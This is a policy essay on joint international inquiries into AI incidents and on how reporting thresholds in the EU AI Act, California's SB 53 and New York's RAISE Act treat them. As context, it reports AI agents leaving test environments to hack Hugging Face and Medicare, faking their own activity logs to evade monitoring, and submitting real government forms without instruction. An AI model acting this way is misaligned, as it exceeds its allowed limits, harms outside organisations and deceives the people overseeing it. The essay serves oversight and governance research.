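# Joint investigation of AI incidents and minimum international safety standards

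## What a joint inquiry and a minimum standard are, and the steps between them

Under proposals for joint investigation of AI incidents, governments would investigate serious AI failures together and turn what they learn into safety rules for developers in every participating country. Governments have handled air accidents in roughly this way for decades, but most of the institutions and procedures needed to do the same for AI do not exist.

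That became a practical problem in 2026, when AI agents broke into the systems of outside organisations. Agents under test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, and that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test run.

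Investigations followed, but each was limited to a single jurisdiction or depended on the company's consent. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general among those investigating the Hugging Face breach. The EU's AI Office opened its own investigation, and OpenAI allowed METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, to investigate. The closest thing to an international inquiry was *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. The panel relied on the companies' own disclosures and METR's findings, and it made no recommendations. No international body appears to have had a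 duty to find out why the agents acted as they did, or the power to demand the evidence.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Some writers also include danger in the definition, such as Hatz (2025), who uses the term in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* for highly capable models whose abilities could pose a severe risk to public safety.

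Nobody can measure a model's capability before it exists, so lawmakers have used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train the model, as a stand-in. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10^25 operations. A US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold ten times higher. This measure is rough. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that it misses any capability a developer adds after training, for example by letting the model reason for longer over each answer.

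*UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (Global Issues, 2026) distinguishes AI agents, which are software that carries out tasks on its own on a user's behalf, from chatbots, which wait for each question. An agent is usually a model plus ordinary software, known as scaffolding, that lets the model use tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, failure or use causes harm or breaches the limits people have set on the system. The system doesn't have to malfunction. For example, when people used the chatbot Grok to make fake images of others without their consent, the harm came from how they used it. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites a peak of about 6,700 such images an hour.

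Official definitions are often narrower than this. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the main ones and found that they disagree on whether harm must already have happened. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, counts only events that have caused harm. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, also includes events that nearly caused harm. Sidhu and colleagues also raise the unsettled question of whether a fault that recurs across a thousand copies of a model is one incident or a thousand.

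A near miss is an event that caused no incident but could foreseeably have caused one. For example, a test environment that was supposed to be sealed might have a working internet connection for a week before an engineer notices, without any agent using it or anyone being harmed.

A control incident is an incident in which an AI agent takes significant actions, without being instructed to, that breach its operator's limits or oversight. The term comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, the US agencies for standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity. ("Super Intelligence" has been the US administration's official name for all AI since September 2026.) *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an example. Anthropic, the developer of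 the Claude models, was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August, none of which the department processed.

The separate term covers cases like this one, in which nobody had hacked the model. A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system, while a control incident originates with an AI system. An event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers. If an attacker tricks the agent into misbehaving, however, the agencies treat its actions as instructed and do not count them as the primary cause of a control incident.

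A joint inquiry is a technical investigation in which more than one state takes part. Its purpose is to find causes, not to assign blame. For example, Australian and American investigators would be holding a joint inquiry if they examined the records of the Medicare breach together and published what went wrong, without deciding who should pay for it.

A minimum standard is a requirement that every participating state applies to its developers and may make stricter. For example, it might require developers to keep full records of what their agents do in tests for at least a year. A country could extend that period to three years but could not shorten it to six months.

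### From threshold to sanction

Eight steps lie between a failure in one laboratory and a rule that holds for all of them.

| Step | What it hands on | What goes missing without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold: the test for which events a developer must report | A shared idea of what counts | Each developer picks what to disclose |
| Report: from the developer to a public authority | Facts, dates and preserved evidence | Officials hear from the victim or the press |
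| Notification: one government's warning to another, or to an international body | A reason for other states to look for the same failure | Other states leave the same weakness open |
| Joint inquiry | Causes, with the evidence for them | Governments rely on the company's account |
| Safety recommendation: a change that the inquiry proposes, and that its addressee must answer but need not adopt | A specific fix and a reply on the record | The findings sit in a report |
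| Minimum standard | One requirement for every developer | One firm repairs the fault and its rivals do not |
| Check: by inspectors or auditors | Evidence of who complies | Nobody can tell a kept promise from a broken one |
| Sanction: a penalty for breaking the standard | A reason to comply | Ignoring the standard costs less than meeting it |

The first problem in 2026 was the threshold for reporting. According to Fischer and Presta, no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold in California's law, or the nearly identical one in the New York and Illinois laws that take effect at the start of 2027. OpenAI did report the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, though it is unclear whether it had to, and the Office judged the disclosure insufficient. Even a perfect report would not have led automatically to the next steps. Zaheed Kara notes in GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving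 Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, that the EU regime does not require an independent outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons by developers across the industry.

The Medicare case went wrong at the reporting step. OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government, then emailed a general public inbox. The email also wasn't a notification, because it came from a company, not a government. A government warned by another government at least knows that someone in authority has read the warning.

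A weakness in an early step carries through to the later ones. Gomez and colleagues designed criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, then tested them on paper against ten real and structured cases. Five came out as needing international coordination, two as worth an alert, and three dropped out. The criteria turned out to depend on whether anyone holds the relevant data and whether anyone has defined the harm. Nobody can score an undefined harm, so it cannot meet a threshold. Gomez and colleagues tested their own criteria, and ten cases are too few to show how often this happens, but the mechanism is hard to dispute. It also affects the steps after reporting. An inquiry can only examine incidents that met the threshold, and a standard that rests on one well-documented accident will fit that accident best.

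Later steps in the chain also affect earlier ones. A developer that expects a penalty for whatever it reports has a strong reason to report late and say little, so a badly designed sanction can discourage the reports on which every other step depends. GovAI's brief therefore recommends that lawmakers pilot safe harbours, which are legal promises that, within stated limits, regulators will not use a prompt, candid report to punish whoever made it.

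### What people hope to borrow from aviation and nuclear energy

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a UN agency, established by a 1944 convention, through which 193 countries cooperate on air transport. Its governing Council of 36 states adopts technical standards as annexes to that convention, as SKYbrary's *International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO)* explains. ICAO describes applying the standards as "a sovereign regulatory responsibility" of each state, and does not itself run airlines or police airports.

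The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dates from 1957 and reports to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, according to EBSCO's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*. It promotes nuclear safety and the peaceful use of nuclear technology. It also runs safeguards, which NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* describes as a way to ensure that the civilian nuclear work the agency assists does not serve a military purpose. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept these safeguards.

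People look to ICAO as a precedent for the middle steps. Its Annex 13 obliges states to investigate near misses as well as accidents, without assigning blame, and ICAO also writes the safety standards. They look to the IAEA as a precedent for checking compliance, because its inspectors enter other countries' facilities. The IAEA is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because its compulsory inspections are meant to catch states diverting nuclear material to weapons, and a reactor can pass them and still be unsafe.

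Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and many of their writers reject copying any single institution. They instead use the nuclear comparison to describe rivalry between states, with terms such as deterrence and arms races, and to make bold proposals easier to discuss, since statesmen once seriously considered handing atomic energy to an international authority. They also draw warnings from it. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the early American scheme for international control, because it saw an attempt to lock in American dominance. Other countries would probably reject a limit on AI training for the same reason if it happened to freeze the leading country's advantage.

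Hatz argues that the analogy can be useful without close similarity, because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is a result in itself. That is a fair reason to study the IAEA, but not a reason to build a similar body for AI. The literature is optimistic about domestic safety rules, including incident reporting, but much more doubtful about international institutions. A joint inquiry needs both the domestic rules and the international institutions to work.

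AI models are easy to copy. Regulators can ground every aircraft of a faulty type, but once a developer has released a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), no one can recall the copies. AI also changes from month to month, so a model may be out of service before investigators finish studying it. Their recommendations would therefore have to address how developers train and test models in general, not just how to fix the one that failed.

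A few private firms in rival countries build frontier AI models, whereas states ran the early nuclear programmes. The information an inquiry most needs is both a trade secret and a strategic asset. Ding, whose study Hatz reviews, looked at American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. For the more complex technologies, sharing required a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. A joint inquiry into a frontier model would face the same problem from the start.

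Finally, no one can cleanly separate AI's military uses from its civilian ones. ICAO covers civil aviation and not air forces, but the same AI model can serve a travel agency and a defence ministry. The exercise by Gomez and colleagues excluded three cases. One of them involved military targeting with AI, and it was excluded because existing rules exempt military systems, however serious the harm.

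These differences are a bigger obstacle to inspection than to inquiry. Inspectors need continuing access to every developer in every rival state, while investigators need access to one developer after one event, when that developer and its government are under pressure to explain themselves. The UN panel also argues in its brief for investigating jointly, because AI failures cross borders and no single country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), panel member Qinghua Lu credits aviation, medicine and cybersecurity with learning to manage high-risk systems, but warns that their practices may not be enough for more capable agents.

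### Learning, accountability and crisis warning

Much of the argument about AI incidents arises because people want different things from the same report. An engineer wants to learn what failed so that it does not happen again, which requires candour, time and reports of many near misses. A prosecutor or plaintiff wants to establish who is responsible. A government handling an emergency wants an immediate warning, even if half of it turns out to be wrong.

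These aims conflict. Hoefer observes that a candid report of what failed and what the engineers knew at the time is as valuable to a plaintiff as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Warning others promptly can also conflict with establishing what happened. OpenAI, for example, apologised to Australia for waiting to complete its internal investigation when it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

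Some critics think accountability is being neglected. Nguyen and colleagues argue that talk of "rogue" agents hides management's decisions, and that investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour risk building the company's defence for it. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, similarly complain that the UN panel presented corporate misconduct as a technical mystery. These critics are right that an inquiry confined to the model would miss a great deal, but a no-blame inquiry can also ask who approved the test, who was supposed to be watching and why the safeguards were thin. It can leave liability to courts and regulators, provided they actually pursue it in a separate proceeding.

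In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, a body of leading AI developers, treats information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as distinct channels.

The purpose also determines how low to set the threshold. For learning, it should be low enough to catch near misses. For accountability, proven harm is the natural trigger. A warning system needs a short list of events that trigger it even if no one has been harmed yet. The World Health Organization has such a list for disease, and a country must report even a single case of smallpox at once. Gomez and colleagues propose an equivalent list for AI with three events: a model helping someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer losing control of its own system.

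## Deciding which incidents must be reported

The wording of a reporting threshold determines which incidents a government hears about. Drafters have to decide whether harm must already have happened, whether to judge events one at a time or together, whether to cover models still in training or testing, and whether to define the threshold in numbers or leave it to judgement. The choices made in AI laws mostly differ from those in the rules for epidemics, nuclear reactors and banks.

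### Four choices, and how other fields made them

If a rule requires reports only after actual harm, reports will be few and easy to verify, but some dangers leave no time to act once people start getting hurt. The World Health Organization's binding International Health Regulations address this problem by requiring countries to always report four diseases: smallpox, polio from wild poliovirus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. For any other event, officials ask whether its impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could well spread across borders, and whether it could well lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Countries must report the event if at least two answers are yes, so an unusual cluster of mild cases near an airport can qualify before anyone has died.

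Nuclear regulators grade events on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990. Level 0 is a deviation with no safety significance, levels 1 to 3 are incidents, and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below, and Chernobyl and Fukushima both rate 7. Raters consider harm to people and the environment, the state of the radiation barriers inside the plant, and defence in depth, which is how many of the backup protections still worked. Defence in depth is the most interesting criterion for AI because it can put an event as high as level 3 when no radiation has escaped. A 1989 fire at the Vandellòs plant in Spain rated 3 on that basis. Each country rates its own events and uses INES to explain their severity to the public. The scale does not create a legal duty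 to report.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at financial firms, accounts for small failures that add up by requiring firms to group incidents that share a root cause. Two such outages within six months can count as one major incident if together they meet the criteria, even if neither would alone.

When an AI agent is involved, it is hard even to define a single incident. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that an incident involving an agent unfolds over a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory accesses, while an ordinary AI failure may involve only one input and one output. Someone has to decide where in that sequence the incident began, if only because the reporting deadline depends on it.

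Product-safety law usually starts to apply when a product reaches customers. That is too late for some AI incidents, because a developer's most capable model exists inside the company before anyone outside can use it, and the breakout at OpenAI happened during a test. But developers routinely make their models misbehave on purpose, so a rule that covers models before release has to exempt misbehaviour that a test was meant to provoke, while still requiring a report when a model gets out of the test environment.

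Numerical thresholds let a developer and a regulator agree quickly on whether an event must be reported, but events just below the threshold go unreported. A word like "serious" avoids that cutoff but leaves the first decision to the company with the most to lose. DORA falls between these approaches. Gomez and colleagues list its main triggers: more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, two or more EU member states involved, and a cost above €100,000. An incident that affects a critical service must generally meet two of these to count as major, unless it involves a malicious break-in. Firms can check these thresholds with data they already have, and an incident can meet them without being a catastrophe.

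### What the AI rules require

Under Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act, an incident or malfunction of an AI system counts as a "serious incident" only once it has led, directly or indirectly, to one of four results: a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

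The deadlines depend on the kind of AI. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if it disrupts critical infrastructure. The two-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement", an unlawful act that affects people in several member states. Within these limits, the provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did, and it may send an incomplete report first.

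In 2026 the EU passed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed much of the Act. Pustozerova and colleagues report that the requirements for high-risk systems in Chapter III now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The reporting duty in Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed chapter, so the duty probably covers hardly any systems yet.

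Frontier models come instead under Article 55, which the postponement of Chapter III does not affect. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for these reports, ranging from two to 15 days. The code also adds serious cybersecurity breaches, a category missing from Article 3(49), and gives signatories five days to make a first report of one.

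Secondary accounts of California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act or SB 53, often get the threshold wrong. They tend to give it as 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. In the statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, those figures belong to the definition of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. What a developer must report is a "critical safety incident", which is any of the following:

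- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

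One injury is therefore enough to require a report if a developer loses control of its model or someone steals the weights. The large figures apply directly when a catastrophic risk comes true. They apply only indirectly to deception, which is the only category that requires no harm.

The statute also defines "critical safety incident" twice, and a theft of weights that causes only property damage counts under the whistleblower definition but not the reporting one. Gomez and colleagues quote the whistleblower definition, which makes the reporting duty look a little wider than it is. Under the reporting definition, if someone stole the weights of the most capable model in the world, the developer would not have to report it until somebody was hurt.

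California law gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law covers models used internally as well as released products, but only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It requires a yearly review of whether its definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer are still right, but that review does not include the definition of a critical safety incident.

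New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same four-part definition but requires faster reporting. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives developers 72 hours, starting when they conclude that an incident has occurred or when they learn enough to reasonably believe it has. The second trigger is a good addition because, under California's wording, a developer could argue that it hasn't "discovered" a critical safety incident while its lawyers are still deciding whether the event is one. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the state office in charge may also add reporting requirements by regulation, so New York could fix its threshold without passing another law.

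The broadest American definitions are voluntary. When NIST, NSA and CISA defined a control incident in October 2026, they included events during development and evaluation, events that affect nobody outside the company, and breaches of rules that the operator never stated. Their examples include hacking, unauthorised payments, unauthorised control of physical equipment and near misses. The definition's weak point is that an agent's uninstructed actions must be "significant" to count. The agencies tell developers to set their own criteria and severity scores, and list severity scoring as an area for future work, so two laboratories could both follow the guidance and classify the same event differently.

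| Rule | Must harm have happened? | Does it cover training and internal tests? | Time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Mostly not | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Yes, though the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Unclear for unreleased models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
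| California, SB 53 | Yes, except when a model deceives its developer | Yes | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | Yes | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| US federal guidance on control incidents | No | Yes | Voluntary |

### The Hugging Face breach under each rule

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The breach is a hard case for these rules because it was obviously dangerous, but nobody was physically hurt.

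Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. That is clearly right on most parts of the definition. The case was not about stolen model weights. OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but this injured no one. The agents' conduct matches kinds that the law associates with catastrophic risk, including unsupervised cyberattacks and evading a developer's control, but no public evidence puts the damage near a billion dollars.

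Whether the incident was reportable as deception is harder to decide. The law excludes deception only when it occurs in an evaluation designed to bring it out, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore reads the exclusion too broadly when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. METR's investigation found that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring. The deception must also have shown "materially increased catastrophic risk", and reasonable lawyers could disagree about whether it did. Snow gave the state's view before METR published this evidence in late August. Even so, the office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make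 every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

New York's definition is the same, so the answer there would probably have been the same too, only with less time to reach it.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but that doesn't show it had to, and a lawyer could argue either side. Nobody died and no critical infrastructure went down. KQED reported that it was unclear whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners. If they had, this may have breached data-protection law and therefore fundamental rights. The event fits the code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches much better. However, the AI Act does not apply to research and testing on a model before its release, and at least one of the models involved was unreleased.

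This incident is easiest to classify under the federal guidance. It was a control incident because the agents took significant, uninstructed actions that breached the operator's limits. A rule on reporting near misses might have helped even earlier. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, weeks before the attack. If that activity amounted to a near miss, a mandatory version of the guidance would have required OpenAI to report it while officials still had time to ask questions.

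The breach would also have been reportable under the older regimes, if their tests are applied by analogy. It was unusual, and it spread from one organisation to another over the internet, with no border to stop it, so it meets two of the criteria in the health regulations. An AI scale modelled on INES would rate it for the failed containment alone.

Even OpenAI seems embarrassed to have sidestepped the threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company, which had opposed the law, now wants it tougher. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that an earlier bill of his, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident, but he is not a neutral judge of that. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer standard. It describes SB 53 as a way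 to generate evidence about AI risks to inform later policy, and concludes that California still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. A threshold that let this breach go unreported is too high for that purpose, even if the state interpreted it correctly.

### A stress test on ten incidents

One breach could be a fluke. The stress test by Gomez and colleagues is more systematic, and they found no earlier study that had tried AI escalation criteria on real incidents. Their eight criteria draw on existing AI law and on the rules for health, finance and other fields. An assessor works through them in order:

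1. Did AI help to cause the event?
2. Does an existing rule exclude it, as many do for military systems?
3. Did a model help someone towards a weapon of mass destruction, did someone steal a model's weights, or did a developer lose control? Any of these goes straight to escalation.
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them as a group.
5. What kind of harm has it done, and has the harm reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
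6. Does containing it take more than one country?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that has effects in another?
8. If people only just averted harm, did the event expose a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The outcome is "escalate" for severe harm that crosses borders, and "alert" for a revealing near miss or a cross-border event that is not severe. An alert means sharing information or offering help. The outcome for anything else is "discard". For each of ten cases, Gomez and colleagues asked which criterion would have identified it and on what evidence, then varied details such as the number of countries affected to see when the answer would change.

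| Incident | Result | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers use an AI coding tool for espionage in several countries | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
| Grok users make sexualised fake images without consent | Escalate | Severity, once grouped |
| A platform for AI agents leaves its database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate | Severity, once grouped |
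| A coding agent publicly attacks a software maintainer who rejected its work | Alert | Not severe enough; operator and model unknown |
| Alleged plot to use ricin, a poison | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| AI selects military targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| A developer allegedly fails to warn police about a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard | AI could have revealed the danger but did not cause it |
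| Russian military intelligence funds AI-written fake news | Escalate | Grouping, spread and permanence |
| A Russian network seeds AI training data with propaganda | Escalate | Grouping, spread and permanence |

The criteria worked best on the espionage case, a distinct and severe event in which the AI's role was easy to see. The most troubling discarded case is the ricin case, which failed at the first question because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Confirming that would take an investigation, but discarded cases aren't investigated. The EU's wording handles this better because it requires only a reasonable likelihood of a causal link.

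Two of the five escalations are also less certain than they appear. Gomez and colleagues report that the deepfake and psychological-harm cases escalated on severity once grouped, but also that neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm on the scale they used. Both scored level 3 in several categories, and the scale has no way to combine those scores. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and a stricter assessor might have escalated only three cases.

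Gomez and colleagues draw four patterns from the exercise in what current rules miss. The first is that rules require confirmed harm before a report is due, even for dangers that call for earlier action. Gomez and colleagues would drop that requirement where there is little time to intervene, where severe and irreversible harm is likely, and where no single party can see both the danger and its result. For example, a developer may see its model help someone towards a weapon but will not see what the person does next. The paper's best argument for compulsory reporting is that the only people who know about the danger also have the least reason to report it.

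Some thresholds are also impossible to apply in practice. To know whether its model has infringed "obligations under Union law" on fundamental rights, a developer would have to list every such obligation, decide what infringes each one and check its own data for signs of infringement. California's numerical thresholds are easy to apply but exclude harmful incidents that fall below them. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes them documented psychological harm. It falls far short of both figures, and it would probably not meet the rest of the definition either, which requires death or bodily injury.

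The remaining two patterns concern harms that are small or continuous, and they need some arithmetic.

The test is weak because Gomez and colleagues chose the ten incidents and wrote the criteria themselves, and no independent panel had decided the right answers beforehand. They acknowledge that another team might have judged the borderline cases differently. They examined the law as it stood in April 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, which would presumably have met their third criterion immediately.

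### How small harms add up unseen

Suppose that a fault leads a popular AI agent to make an unauthorised payment of $500 from each of 2.5 million bank accounts. The total loss is $1.25 billion, which is more than California's $1 billion threshold. But the threshold applies to "a single incident", and the statute has no rule for grouping losses that would settle whether the incident is the fault or each payment. A developer that counts each payment separately has nothing to report, even though the fault as a whole would count as a catastrophe.

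The Grok images are a real case of this. At the peak rate of 6,700 an hour, a full day would produce about 160,000 images. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single image might score 2 or 3 on their five-point scale, so a rule that applied to each image separately and started at level 4 would cover none of them. If every image showed a different person, a count of people, like DORA's count of clients, would pass 100,000 in about 15 hours. The true count would be lower, though still above zero, because many images surely showed the same people.

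Grouping doesn't help with continuous harm that has no clear start or end. OpenAI has disclosed that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. If that share doubled over a year, another 500,000 people a week would show those signs, but there would still be no specific date from which to count 15 days. Gomez and colleagues call this a standing condition. Counting it as an incident would mean counting one every day, which would make the reports useless as a warning, but if it isn't counted, no one has to tell the government about it.

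One proposal is to copy the way banks handle fraud. A bank expects some losses, sets a tolerance, and raises the alarm when losses exceed it. For AI, the trigger would be an abnormal change in how common or how severe a harm is. Developers would first have to agree on what they are counting, which they don't yet. OpenAI's risk factors overlap only partly with what Anthropic calls "disempowerment potential". Anthropic found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations it analysed, and they became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Developers would then have to measure continuously, instead of publishing occasional snapshots as they have so far, and only then could anyone set a tolerance. The order matters because a developer that starts measuring before there is a shared definition ends up choosing its own baseline.

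This seems right to me as a matter of design for chatbots with hundreds of millions of users.

A tolerance would do little for rare, sudden failures such as the Hugging Face breach, because there are too few cases to form a baseline. It can therefore only supplement an ordinary threshold.

### Too many reports or too few

The objection that a lower threshold would overwhelm officials has some merit. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) cites a disclosure by the UK AI Security Institute, which recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people across ten evaluation runs. At that rate, a developer that made 500 such runs a year and reported every case separately would submit about 950 reports. The AI Incident Database, which collects public reports from around the world, recorded 362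 incidents in 2025. Those ten runs may well have produced more cases than usual, but a small state office could still receive more reports than it can read and miss an important one.

A less obvious problem with a high reporting threshold is that nobody can tell whether developers are complying. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. With a threshold as high as that law's, a year without reports could mean that nothing happened, that many incidents fell just below the threshold, or that developers ignored the law. With a lower threshold, officials can learn more from an absence of reports. If evaluators elsewhere see misbehaviour in most of their runs and one large developer reports none for a year, officials know which developer to question.

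Officials can also sort through a large number of reports, but they can't recover information that nobody reported. The rules should therefore cover many kinds of incident but require urgent reports of only a few. Developers would have to report a short list of dangerous events within a day or so, whether or not anyone had been hurt. Near misses and minor control incidents could go into a periodic summary, with counts and a few lines on each type. California already has a suitable channel, since large developers must send the state a quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Adding a tally of near misses would take little extra work. Officials would still have to read the summaries, and a developer could still put something important in a table where they might miss it, but that is better than receiving no reports of these incidents.

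### How far national rules differ

Most countries are far from having this argument. Schwab and colleagues mapped the AI rules in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas they examined, which were risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of all the provisions were binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. The study leaves out the United States and China, so it covers only countries that receive frontier models built elsewhere.

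Near misses are the least covered by reporting rules. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that requires developers to report them. Schwab and colleagues found the same gap across their twenty jurisdictions, along with a lack of rules for grouping related incidents. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which a largely Chinese group of experts wrote with a co-lead from Cambridge, used public information to assess a different sample of 24 countries. Fewer than 30% of them, or at most seven, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The group's definition of an AI incident requires actual consequences, such as injury or property loss, so near misses need a separate category.

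Deadlines vary even where the definitions match. Once New York's law takes effect, a developer could report the same incident to New York on the third day and to California on the fifteenth without missing either deadline.

In many countries the duty to report comes from older rules, such as those for financial supervision, and covers only what those rules already covered. Schwab and colleagues found that such duties usually fall on the firms that use AI, not on the developers that build the models. A bank might therefore have to tell its supervisor when an AI agent fails, while a travel agency using the same model would have no authority to report to. The developer, the only party that could spot the common fault, would not have to report to either government.

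## Getting incidents reported and passed to other governments

Before a government can warn others about an AI incident, the developer has to notice that something went wrong, then tell the people affected and its own government. In 2026, much of the delay in passing on this news came before developers knew that anything had happened.

### Where the time went in three cases

Hoefer distinguishes between when an incident occurred, when the developer detected it, and when the developer disclosed it. Legal deadlines normally run from detection, so an incident that sits unnoticed in a developer's logs does not trigger a deadline.

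The Medicare breach has the fullest timeline because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, about a "security vulnerability". The email offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but it went to the agency's public inbox, where it arrived at 2:42 am.

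Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Staff began checking the claim after the weekend and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long", as Kobie reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI* (2026).

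The news took 92 days to reach the Prime Minister's office. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI documented the breach. OpenAI then did not disclose it for at least 29 days, and the Australian government took nine more to pass the message up internally. Albanese had good reason to complain, but sending the same email on 12 August would have shortened the delay by less than a third.

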